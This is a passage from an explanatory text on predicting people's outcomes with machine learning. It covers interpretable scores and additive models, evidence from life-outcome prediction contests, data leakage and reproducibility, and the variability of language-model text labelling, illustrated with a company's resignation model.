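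Suppose the software chooses the company's original five lines and a constant of −4. The predicted risk is then:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(points − 4)))

The route planner has 4 points, 2 of them for short service, so the risk is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. Nobody needs to repeat the calculation, because the company can print the results below the five lines:

| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
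| Risk of resigning | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

The software looks for the point values that give the smallest sum of errors across all 4,000 people. If the planner in the example did resign, their record adds 0.69 to that sum. It would add 0.31 if they had 5 points and 1.31 if they had 3. Giving more points for short service would therefore reduce the error on this record but increase it for newcomers who stayed.

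An additive model replaces each fixed number of points with a curve:

total = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

The curve for years of service might fall steeply for two years and then level off. A reader looks up the planner's value on each curve and adds the results. Explainable boosting machines, a popular version of this kind of model, build each curve from many small trees. Adding separate curves can't capture the joint effect of low pay and a long commute, so analysts sometimes add a term for a pair of features, which they can display as a small grid.

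*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) suggests, as a rule of thumb, decision trees for categories that combine in complicated ways and additive models for continuous measurements. Points-based scores suit courts and hospitals, where staff may want to memorise them.

### Comparisons on tables of data

One of Rudin's best-known examples is a list of three rules that a computer fitted to records from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

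- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

The list and COMPAS have similar rates of false alarms and of missed cases. This is strong evidence against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence about machine learning in general, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps the formula secret.

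Credit scoring offers a better test. In 2018 the credit-score company FICO ran a contest that asked entrants to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable additive model instead and won a prize. Interpretable models did as well as opaque ones on the contest's data. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) report in *Against Predictive Optimization* that FICO kept simpler regression models in its own business after finding that complex ones were only slightly better.

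Other comparisons have found a small loss. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 classification tasks from biology and drug research, in which interpretable models were less accurate than opaque combinations of models, but only to a limited extent. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), on tables of data, particularly small ones, additive models remain competitive with neural networks, but boosted trees generally beat neural networks. A company that wants to know how much accuracy it would lose should therefore compare its interpretable model with boosted trees.

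An organisation should also try more than one type of readable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. When the outcome was a quantity, explainable boosting machines and methods that search for a formula did best. When it was a yes-or-no outcome, such as resigning, no method was consistently best. Methods designed to produce very small models took much longer to train. The benchmark didn't include opaque models, so it can't show how much accuracy a readable model loses.

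The loss of accuracy depends more on how small the model is than on how readable it is. Rudin and colleagues concede that a model almost always loses some accuracy when it is made smaller, especially if it is already tiny. The loss may also affect some people more than others. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) found that additive models using few features often had larger errors on minority classes than those using more. The logistics company might lose little accuracy by going from 500 trees to thirty curves, but noticeably more by going down to five lines.

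Rudin suggests two possible laws. One would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The other would only require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The second, weaker law seems easier to defend, because the loss of accuracy varies between datasets and organisations would have to measure it.

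### The Fragile Families Challenge

A simpler model may lose little accuracy when predicting how people's lives will turn out. The best-known evidence comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest based on the US family study in which many variables had been blanked out for privacy. The organisers asked researchers to use data on 4,242 families, from a child's birth to age nine, to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades and material hardship. None of the 160 teams submitted a very accurate model, and the best models only modestly outperformed a linear regression with four variables chosen by a domain expert.

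The contest measured accuracy with R², which compares a model's errors with those from predicting the average for everybody:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the average)

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for everyone. It can be negative when the model is tested on people who weren't in the training data.

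A model with a low R² can still be useful. Suppose 10% of the company's staff resign each year, and a model correctly splits the workforce into one half with a 5% risk of resigning and another with a 15% risk. Its R² is only about 0.03, even though people in the second half are three times as likely to leave. The employer could learn very little from this model about any one person, but something about the two groups.

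### 484 outcomes and a test of skill

The six outcomes could have been an unlucky choice, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, used data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes, from how often a teenager eats breakfast to the household's income. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. They chose the best model using one set of records and measured its accuracy on another, because using the same records for both would have overstated its accuracy.

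The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. A few outcomes were much more predictable, such as whether the child's biological parents were married to each other (0.63) and household income (0.53). Measures that combined several survey answers were somewhat more predictable than single answers, with a median R² of 0.06 against 0.02.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a complex model was worth the trouble. Cantrell and colleagues borrow the idea of skill from meteorologists, who check whether a forecast beats a simple guess, for example that tomorrow will be like today:

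skill = R² of the winning model − R² of a simple benchmark

The benchmark used only the feature with the strongest linear link to the outcome, yet the median skill was 0.01. Among the most accurately predicted tenth of outcomes, the median R² was 0.35 but the median skill was only 0.06. The one-feature model was better for 31% of outcomes.

The teenagers' height was one of the rare outcomes with high skill:

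| Model of height at age fifteen | R² |
|---|---|
| sex only | 0.33 |
| sex and height percentile at age nine | 0.62 |
| winning model | 0.62 |

The winning model's skill was 0.29, but a simple model with one well-chosen extra feature matched it. The figure was high because the benchmark was poor, not because machine learning had discovered a complicated pattern. A vendor could exaggerate a product's skill in the same way, so an organisation should compare the product with the best simple model its own experts can suggest.

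The method may understate how accurate complex models can be. Cantrell and colleagues ranked features by how strongly each was linked to the outcome on its own, and passed at most 50 of them to each model. This could discard a feature that matters only in combination with another, as low pay mattered only for people with a long commute. But the winning teams in the earlier contest didn't have to select features this way and got similar results, so the restriction probably didn't reduce accuracy much.

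### Predicting births in the Netherlands

*Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (Sivak, Pankowska and colleagues, 2024) lists several possible explanations for the poor results of the Fragile Families Challenge: scientists may not understand child development well enough, the outcomes may be inherently unpredictable, or the survey may have had too few families for machine learning. Sivak, Pankowska and colleagues designed a new contest that could test the last explanation, because the Dutch government's registers cover the whole population.

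*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a task in which 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. Some had access to the registers, which gave them about four million people to train on, while the survey's training set had known outcomes for only 987 people.

The contest measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted births that happened) and recall (the share of actual births that a model predicted):

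F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best survey model had a precision of 91% and a recall of 66%, which gives 0.76.

| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts, such as age, partner and existing children | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| People's own plans to have children | not available | 0.64 |
| Best model | 0.59 | 0.76 |

Here the best models did three times as well as a simple model based on demographic facts. Part of the gap may come from the probability cut-offs used to predict a birth. The simple models predicted a birth only when its probability was at least 50%, and few people reach that level when about 15% have a child. Several teams instead tuned their cut-offs to get a high F1 score.

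The survey result is more favourable to simple models. A model that used only people's stated plans did at least as well as 62% of the submissions, and the best model improved on it by just 0.12. An employer might likewise learn more by asking staff whether they plan to leave than by collecting 3,000 features, though staff have reasons not to answer truthfully.

More data and newer methods helped surprisingly little. The best register model, an ordinary set of boosted trees, gained almost nothing from training on more than about 100,000 people. A language model and another neural network, both trained on people's life histories, scored slightly lower at 0.57. When Sivak and colleagues compared the best register and survey models on the same people, the register model was no better.

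Chance accounts for some of the remaining error. Two couples with the same plans and health may conceive in different months, and one pregnancy may not last. Sivak and colleagues simulated these events and contraceptive failures, and estimated that even a model with all the relevant facts would reach an F1 score of only 0.86 to 0.96. The best models fell well short of that, so they may have lacked important information or missed patterns in their data. The simulation may also have left out other kinds of chance.

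### Where a complex model may still do better

These results do not prove that people's lives are inherently unpredictable. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) point out that the Fragile Families data had three times as many features as families, and that the families were poorer than average and their children at a volatile age. They also describe how researchers interviewed 40 of the families to find out why predictions had failed. One girl had better grades than predicted because people outside her immediate family supported her, which the survey had not recorded. In another study, a model of hourly wages among people in their forties reached an R² of 0.53.

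Cantrell and colleagues have so far analysed only half of the families in one survey, with fairly standard methods. They predicted outcomes six years ahead, whereas a welfare agency may need to predict only a few weeks or months ahead, which is probably easier. Complex models may also gain more from government registers, because these cover more people and nobody designed their variables to measure what social scientists care about. The test was too easy in one respect, because all the children belonged to one cohort and the models didn't have to handle behaviour that changes between training and use.

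Newer methods could raise the accuracy of complex models. Nobody has tested TabPFN, the pre-trained network for tables of data, on these 484 outcomes, and language models have improved a great deal since the Dutch contest in 2024. Some of the same advances could also help simple models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a network of the same general kind as TabPFN that produces the curves of an additive model in a single step.

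The case for simple models is weakest for text. Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have the advantage on raw data such as images, sound and writing, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. A points score could include how often an employee writes "leaving", but it would count "leaving the depot at six" the same as "leaving the company". If survey comments and messages matter a lot for predicting resignations, the logistics company would lose more accuracy by insisting on a five-line score.

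### Readable models with bad proxies

A simple model can be easy to read and still measure the wrong thing. The three-rule list from Florida predicts arrests, so it reflects any bias in whom the police arrest. Wang and colleagues note that traditional credit scores have several problems despite their simpler formulas.

A readable model may also be unreliable as a description of the world. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* shows three additive models of the COMPAS data that are similarly accurate but show very different relationships between features and reoffending. Each model correctly shows how it calculates its own predictions, but their accuracy can't be used to tell which relationships are right. The 78 readable scores for Catalan prisoners had the same problem.

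These are good reasons not to trust a model just because it is simple, but they don't favour complex models, which learn from the same flawed labels. A readable model makes some faults easier to find. For example, a judge with the full COMPAS formula could see that the current charge is missing. Rudin and colleagues claim that people can decide whether to trust an interpretable model, not that it deserves trust, and people who read a model may well reject it.

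This defence works better for features than for labels. If the US health care models that used cost as a proxy for need had been five-line scores, every line might still have looked sensible, because the fault was in what the models were meant to predict. An organisation that publishes a points score should therefore state above it, in plain words, what it predicts, such as "a recorded arrest within two years", and who recorded that outcome.

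### Should an organisation score people at all?

The low skill that Cantrell and colleagues found is a reason to replace a complex model with a simple one. They also found low R², which casts doubt on both models, because a simple model that matches a very inaccurate one is also very inaccurate.

Wang and colleagues take the more radical view that "predictive optimization" is illegitimate by default, so developers should have to justify it before critics have to prove any harm. They use the term for systems in which machine learning predicts a person's future and an organisation uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. They studied eight such systems, including COMPAS, a hiring tool and a child welfare tool, and looked for seven flaws in each. The flaws include limited accuracy, bad proxies, a lack of ways to contest a decision, and good predictions that don't lead to good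 decisions. The researchers found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system, though some of that evidence came from similar systems.

In a thought experiment meant to show what is wrong with the general approach, a US state drops its minimum driving age and gives licences to teenagers with a low predicted risk of accidents. Wealth and neighbourhood predict accidents, so families move to richer areas to improve their children's scores. Teenagers who fail can't appeal properly because nobody can tell them why. An interpretable model would help with the appeals but not with the other problems.

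One reply is that somebody still has to make the decision. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which people with little or no criminal justice expertise predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. This result counts against COMPAS, but it gives no reason to expect a judge's intuition to do better. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that organisations may help people less effectively and less consistently if they wrongly conclude that people's lives can't be predicted.

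Wang and colleagues offer alternatives. A university could draw lots among all applicants who meet a minimum standard, which would be more honest than pretending to know who will succeed. An agency could use fixed categories that the public can debate, such as income below a certain level, or try to make more help available. Each option has drawbacks. Few people would want a judge to set bail by lottery, and well-organised groups may get themselves into a favoured category.

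Another reply is that weak predictions can be good enough when little is at stake. Wang and colleagues largely accept this. They would demand less justification when a travel agency uses predictions to target advertisements than when a court uses them to jail people. They would also demand less when people can easily go elsewhere. Their burden of proof seems right for public bodies that impose penalties, but too heavy for an employer deciding which staff to talk to first.

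Suppose the resignation model has an R² of 0.03 and divides the staff into two halves with resignation risks of 5% and 15%. If each conversation takes twenty minutes, it is reasonable to start with the higher-risk half. The same split would be a very poor basis for deciding whom to promote, because 85% of the higher-risk half would stay.

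## Why do machine-learning findings about people often fail to reproduce?

Suppose a vendor tells the logistics company that its software finds 95% of future leavers with few false alarms. The best models predict births and teenagers' lives much less well than that, so the company should first suspect a faulty test. The most likely fault is leakage, which means that the model had information it would not have in real use. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected 22 reviews from 17 fields, all of which had found leakage, affecting 294 papers in total. By May 2024, the running list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. In law, one review found problems in 156 of 171 papers.

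These counts don't show how common leakage is in research as a whole, because Kapoor and Narayanan searched for reviews that reported errors. The counts may also be too low, since most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

Kapoor and Narayanan call a finding reproducible only if the analysis is also correct. In a narrower sense, a finding is reproducible if rerunning the code on the same data gives the same figure, and results inflated by data leakage often meet that standard. The model then performs worse than reported when someone tries it on new people.

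### How the answer gets into the test

Leakage can occur when analysts prepare the data before splitting them into training and test records. For example, leavers are rare, so analysts often duplicate their records to give the model more examples. If they do this before the split, copies of the same record can end up in both sets, and the model can classify the test copies correctly by memorising the training copies. Using all the records to choose the 50 most predictive of 3,000 features also causes leakage, because it favours features that fit the test records by chance.

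A dataset may also contain several records of the same person. *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"* (Varga, 2026) examines a system that reads gestures from drone video, whose developers reported more than 99% accuracy. They had filmed six people and tested the system on a random 10% of the video frames. Because they set aside random frames rather than whole people, the test must have included people who also appeared in the training data.

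Researchers often measure this kind of inflation with AUC, the chance that a model scores a random person who has the outcome above a random person who doesn't (0.5 is guessing). For voice recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease, *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) found that splitting the training and test data by recording instead of by person overstated AUC by 0.11 to 0.20. The models still had an AUC of about 0.69 to 0.78 on new people, so some of what they had learned did apply to people they hadn't been trained on. In a second dataset, which tracked the severity of patients' symptoms over time, the model was no better than predicting the average.

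Another type of leakage uses later information to predict earlier events. Suppose a rival opened a warehouse beside one depot in 2022, and many staff left. With a random split, the model learns the pattern of departures from some of the 2022 records and then "predicts" the others, although nobody at the company knew about the warehouse on 1 January 2022. Old records can also contain later information if personnel staff have since corrected them, so analysts should ideally use a copy of the database from the date of the prediction.

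Finally, a feature may reveal the outcome the model is meant to predict. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for high blood pressure. At the logistics company, "laptop returned" would predict resignations very accurately but would not help a manager prevent them.

### Five yearly records of the same employees

Suppose the logistics company wants more data and takes a snapshot of its personnel records on 1 January of each year from 2020 to 2024. Someone who worked there throughout has five records. The analysts label each record with whether the person had resigned by the end of 2024, then put a random 80% of all records in the training set.

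If a forklift driver has five records, one of them in the test set, and each of the others has an 80% chance of being in the training set, the chance that at least one of them is there is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. The analysts have removed names and staff numbers, but a date of birth and an exact commuting distance identify the driver almost as well. A flexible model can learn that someone born on that day who lives 14.2 miles from the depot resigned, and predict the same outcome for the test record. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) lists the ability to predict who a person is from the features as a useful warning sign.

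*Time-Consistent Prediction in Higher Education* (2026) isolates this effect in an experiment that predicted dropout from six semesters of records on 1,851 students at a Hungarian university. The features, such as gender and place of residence, did not change over time, so later semesters added no information about any student. Yet with a random split of the records, the AUC of boosted trees rose as semesters were added, while that of a simple linear model stayed roughly level. Leakage can therefore make a complex model look better than a simple one when the complex one has only memorised more people.

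To repair its test, the logistics company should:

- label each record with whether the person resigned in the following twelve months
- use only features that it knew on the day of the snapshot
- leave out anyone who had already handed in their notice by then
- train on the snapshots from 2020 to 2023 and test on 2024

The forklift driver may still appear on both sides of this split. *Time-Consistent Prediction in Higher Education* rules that out, but Cerqua, Letta and Pinto (2024), in *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data*, accept it when the aim is to forecast outcomes for the same people or places. They seem to be right about the logistics company, which will know its current staff's history when it scores them next January. A university that wants to score each new intake should keep the students separate. The right split depends on what the organisation wants to know:

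| How analysts split the records | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| at random | nothing the company needs to know |
| by person | accuracy for people the model has never seen |
| by depot | accuracy at a new depot |
| by year | accuracy for next year's resignations |

Cerqua and colleagues measured how much leakage inflates performance, using data on 3,058 US counties from 2000 to 2019. They predicted which counties would see income per person fall in a given year. Random forests had an average AUC of 0.759 when leakage came from splitting the data at random or using features from the same year, compared with 0.708 without leakage. For 2009, a recession year, the AUC was 0.692 with leakage and 0.442 without it. Leakage therefore made the models appear able to predict income falls during the recession, when without it they did worse than guessing.

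Some researchers already split their data by time. *Employee Turnover Prediction* (2025) tests its model on later periods than it was trained on. In *A study on healthcare expenditure in Italian regions via Symbolic Regression*, Rosseti, Caravaggio and colleagues (2026) trained models on data from 1997 to 2013 and tested them on data from 2014 to 2019. The models predicted private health spending fairly well but failed on public spending. A random split might have hidden that failure.

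### Civil-war prediction after the errors were fixed

Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers on predicting civil wars that tested their models on separate data and shared complete code and data. Four of them contained leakage. Those four, all published in leading journals, were also the only ones that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression. Political scientists had come to believe that complex models were far better.

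In three of the papers, the problem came from how the researchers filled in missing values. One team filled the gaps in the training and test data together, and two others wrongly reused a dataset whose gaps had already been filled. If software uses data on which countries had a war to estimate a missing figure, such as national income, the estimate may contain information about the outcome the model is meant to predict. The fourth paper used features that were proxies for civil war itself.

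After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. This is strong evidence because the corrected analyses used the original papers' data and code. It also supports the case for simple models, since the complex models' apparent advantage came almost entirely from the errors.

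A test can also mislead without leakage if it contains too few events. One of the other eight papers reported an AUC of 0.85 for its model, but the test data included only 11 outbreaks of civil war. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than the models it was compared with.

### Measuring leakage in 2,047 datasets

Knowing that leakage exists doesn't tell analysts which kind to look for first. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran a correct analysis and several faulty ones on 2,047 public datasets. Each faulty version contained one deliberate mistake:

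| Mistake | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| rescaling or grouping values using all records | under 0.005 |
| choosing features using all records, where features are numerous | 0.018 |
| replacing a category with its average outcome in all records | 0.021 |
| splitting at random where outcomes change over time | 0.023 |
| reporting the best of ten model settings on the test data | 0.040 |
| reporting the best of ten random seeds | 0.045 |

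The mistake in the first row turned out to be harmless, although it is the one textbooks warn about most. Data preparation seems to matter mainly when it uses the outcome, for example when analysts replace each depot's name with its resignation rate. This would explain why filling in missing values did so much damage in the civil-war papers. The second row should worry the logistics company, which has almost as many features as training records.

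The gains in the last two rows of the table are mostly luck. Suppose ten models are all truly 80% accurate and make unrelated mistakes. On a test with 100 people, the best of the ten will typically score about 86%, and on 1,000 people about 82%. Likewise, the gain from picking a seed had nearly vanished at 5,000 records. In a separate experiment with random forests, Roth found a gain of only 0.016 from picking among ten seeds, so the figure in the table may be high for some methods. Part of the gain from picking settings is real, because some settings are better than others.

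The ranking shouldn't reassure anyone who has repeated records of the same people. Roth mostly used datasets that treat each record as independent, and only 14 had real dates for testing leakage over time. The inflation in the Parkinson's voice data was at least twice any figure in the table.

### Seeds, software and unreported choices

Even an honest analyst may get a different result on a second attempt. In Roth's data, changing the random seed reversed the ranking of two types of model about 10% of the time. A change of seed can therefore overturn a published finding that one method beats another.

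Results can also change when other software is updated, not just when a provider replaces its language model. If a new version of a program changes the default number of features that each decision tree considers, the same code will produce different trees. Hardware can matter too, because processors that add numbers in a different order round them slightly differently.

Fixing all this doesn't help if the original analysts didn't report what they did. The analysts at the logistics company had to decide whether to count retirement as resignation, what to do with blank survey answers, and how to treat agency workers. Five such decisions with three reasonable options each allow 3⁵, or 243, different analyses. *From Guidelines to Practice* (Momeni, Sajid and Kiesel, 2026) cites a large comparison of original and repeated scores in language-processing research. Only 14% of the repeated scores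 matched the originals exactly, and 59% were worse.

### Data that disappear or stay confidential

Social media research often can't be repeated because the data are unavailable. Momeni and colleagues cite reviews in which only about 6% of studies made their datasets available or citable. Twitter typically let researchers share posts' ID numbers but not their text, so anyone repeating a study had to download every post again. They could not recover deleted posts, and the code stopped working if the platform withdrew its download service.

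Posts that disappear after a study collects them are probably not typical. People delete what they regret, and platforms remove abuse, so a new dataset built from the same list of posts may contain milder language. If the result changes, a researcher can't easily tell whether the original finding was wrong or the data has changed.

Outsiders usually never have access to company data. The logistics company can't publish its staff's pay, absences and messages, so other researchers can't check findings based on them. Removing the names would not make publication safe, because the remaining details could still identify people, as they did when the model recognised the forklift driver.

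### Forty-seven attempts to rerun a method

Even when code and data are public, other people may not get them to work. Momeni and colleagues watched 47 people each try to run one method from computational social science, such as finding the themes in a set of texts. Some worked from the documentation on public code-sharing sites. Others got versions that the researchers' institute had documented more carefully, and some of these also came with a computing environment that had the right software already installed.

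| | Sessions | Success rate | Average time | Errors per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original documentation | 18 | 72.2% | 54.5 minutes | 3.6 |
| Better documentation | 19 | 84.2% | 59.6 minutes | 2.9 |
| Better documentation and ready-made environment | 10 | 90.0% | 48.7 minutes | 0.8 |

With so few sessions, the differences in success and time could easily be due to chance. Sessions with the original documentation were also short partly because some people gave up early. The evidence on errors is better. Faults in the code or instructions were significantly rarer with the ready-made environment than in either other group, while better documentation alone made no significant difference.

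Better documentation seemed to help people judge their output. With it, 63% said they could compare their output with a reference result, against 22% with the original documentation. Only 20% of the group with the ready-made environment said they could, apparently because several of that group's methods came without a reference result.

All these success rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Momeni and colleagues had checked beforehand that every method ran, and participants could ask AI tools or a moderator for help. Success meant only that the method ran and produced output, not that it confirmed a published finding.

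### Remedies for a company that publishes nothing

Most proposed remedies assume that outsiders will read a paper and inspect its materials. The logistics company has no outside readers, but it can adapt several of these remedies.

*REFORMS* is a 32-item checklist for research that uses machine learning, covering matters such as missing data, leakage and the population a claim is about. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) wrote it for science and left out companies' everyday predictions, arguing that a company can often see whether its predictions come true, which is a better test than a checklist.

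That is too optimistic for predictions about resignations. The company must wait a year to see who resigns, and managers who act on the scores may change the outcome. It could solve the second problem by leaving a random selection of high scorers off the managers' list. In the meantime, the items on leakage are worth using, as long as someone who didn't build the model checks the answers against the code. Kapoor and Narayanan proposed a similar form with 21 questions and found that it would have caught the errors in all four civil-war papers, but they warn that untrue answers can give false assurance.

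Locked test data are the best protection against choosing a model that scored well by chance. An independent party keeps the outcomes secret and scores the predictions that analysts submit. The company's payroll department could hold last year's resignations and allow one attempt per model, including the model from the vendor with the 95% claim. If analysts may try as often as they like, they will gradually fit their models to the locked data. The test also won't expose a model's use of "laptop returned" if the locked records include that feature. Analysts can avoid this problem by sealing their predictions on 1 January and opening them at the end of the year, because they can't use a fact that doesn't exist yet.

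An archived environment stores the code together with the exact software it ran on. It works just as well if a company keeps it private, alongside the saved model and records that an auditor needs to recompute a score. The law may require the company to keep some of this material anyway. An archive preserves mistakes too, so it doesn't prevent leakage, but it lets the auditor look for errors without first spending weeks getting the code to run.

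With secure data access, outside researchers analyse confidential records on the company's computers and take away only the results. This is the closest a company can get to independent checking without publishing anything. Partial access was not enough for the Houston teachers' expert, so an agreement should cover the full data, the code and the software versions. The company still chooses whom to invite, so a favourable report from those researchers is less convincing than one from a critic.

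Kou (2024), in *From Model Performance to Claim*, argues that researchers should try to replicate the claims made about a model as well as its score. In Kou's example, a team reports that its misinformation detector is 95% accurate and reduces the workload of human moderators. A second team measures only 85% accuracy but finds that moderators still save time, though less than the first team reported. The second team has largely reproduced the claim about workload but not the one about accuracy.

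Kou mainly hopes to hold scientists accountable for the social benefits they promise. The idea may be even more useful inside a company, where managers care less about a model's AUC than about whether it helps them keep staff. To test whether it does, the company could take 400 people with high scores and have managers speak to a random 200 of them. If 20% of that group resign and 30% of the others do, the result supports the claim that the model helps, even if its AUC has fallen since last year. If both groups resign at the same rate, the result would not support the claim, even if the AUC is perfectly reproducible.

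A vague claim can fit almost any result. "Helps managers keep staff" would be true if one person stayed, so the company should write down before the trial how large a difference would justify the cost.

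## What changes when language models read and label text about people?

The company's trial with 400 high scorers works because anyone can check the records to see who resigned. No record shows whether a message reports bullying or whether a survey comment is really about pay, so somebody has to read the text and decide. Many organisations now use a language model for this. They often rent the model from another firm, so they can't archive it alongside their code.

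### From complaints to job applications

To label text, an organisation sends the model the text and a prompt, an instruction that describes the categories. A council could sort complaints by urgency this way, an employer could count the topics in survey comments, and a welfare agency could search case notes for signs of violence at home. Recruiters use language models to score applications against a job description. In an example from Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren's *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), a model rates the weekly goals of university students by how specific they are. "Prepare for the tutorial" gets 0 out of 2, while a goal that lists the five articles the student will read gets 2.

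With this approach, an organisation doesn't have to train a model on thousands of its own examples. But a language model is even harder to explain than the 500 trees, because it computes thousands of internal features from the text using billions of weights that nobody can interpret directly.

How much a wrong label matters depends on its use. Some mistakes cancel out when the company only counts comments, but every mistake affects somebody when it uses labels to shortlist applicants.

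### Why the same message can get two labels

Suppose a driver writes, "Please stop putting me on shifts with Dean, he never lets up." The prompt asks the model to label the message "bullying" or "workload". The model gives each possible next word a score, s, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(word i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σ exp(sⱼ / T)

T is the temperature setting. If T is 1 and "bullying" has a probability of 60% and "workload" 40%, the software draws one at random with those probabilities, and two runs will disagree 48% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "bullying" rises to 69%. It approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero, so researchers who want repeatable labels usually set the temperature to zero.

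That option is disappearing from some products. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) note in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* that the OpenAI models they tested accept only the default temperature when reasoning is switched on, which makes the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. A developer complains on Google's forum that Gemini 3.6 no longer has sampling settings either.

Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee the same label, because computers round numbers as they add them. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the remaining variation in hosted models to this effect. A provider's server handles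 requests from many users in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. The driver's label may therefore depend on how many other people are using the model.

Such tiny differences matter only when two words are almost equally likely to come next. But a reasoning model may write thousands of words, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that one early difference can change the rest of its reasoning. Changing the number or type of processors had similar effects. Providers can avoid the problem with software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, though this may be slower.

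The wording of the prompt is another source of variation. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning and asked two models to sort 500 questions by the kind of answer they called for, such as a number or a person. With the temperature at zero, one model's accuracy was 81% with a prompt that began "Examine the meaning of the question" and 55% with one that began "If someone asks the following question". The prompts made much less difference when the models judged whether political claims were true. (Both models were small and are now old, so current ones may be less sensitive.)

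Finally, the model may change. Fang and colleagues warn that providers can alter hosted models without notice, and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out that OpenAI silently updates versions with "latest" in their names. Providers also withdraw models. *Gemini 2.5 Pro: From 0506 to 0605* (2025) records that Google ended support for its 6 May preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 19 June, so an organisation could not have completed a six-month study with that version.

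A replacement model may make different kinds of mistakes. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that some models are too lenient, which makes online discussion look safer, while others lean towards neutral labels, which makes public opinion look more moderate than it is. If the logistics company switched to a more lenient model in January, reported bullying would fall even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

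### A false difference between two departments

A model can also mislead a company even if it gives the same labels every time. Suppose 20% of messages in both the office and the warehouse report bullying, and the model correctly flags 90% of these in each. Warehouse staff insult each other as a joke, so the model wrongly flags 15% of their other messages, compared with 5% in the office.

| Per 1,000 messages | Office | Warehouse |
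|---|---|---|
| Report bullying | 200 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 40 | 120 |
| Total flagged | 220 (22%) | 300 (30%) |

If the two departments send the same number of messages, the model labels 90% of them correctly, which sounds good enough. But the personnel department would wrongly conclude that the warehouse has a worse problem, and might send the warehouse's managers on a course. Collecting more messages would make the false difference look more certain.

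The comparison fails because the error rates differ between departments. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the other messages in both, it would report 26% for each. That would overstate the amount of bullying but correctly show no difference.

### Wrong conclusions from 13 million labels

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures how often labelling errors change a study's conclusion. It uses 37 annotation tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a UK party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models produced 13 million labels, with at least five prompts for each task.

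The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with human labels and again with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels produced a statistically significant difference that the human labels didn't show, missed one that they did show, or reversed its direction. Their overall measure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference:

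risk = (false differences + missed differences + reversed differences) / 2

The first rate is calculated over the hypotheses where human labels showed no difference, and the other two over those where human labels showed one. For GPT-4o, the best model, the rates were 26.3%, 31.7% and 4.3%, which gives a risk of 31%. The smallest models had a risk of about 50%, barely better than the 53% for labels chosen at random.

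Baumann and colleagues found that high labelling accuracy reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but did not eliminate it. In one task, labels with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Across tasks, the risk ranged from 5% for recognising humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology. Random sampling of the models' outputs can't explain these results, because the temperature was set to zero.

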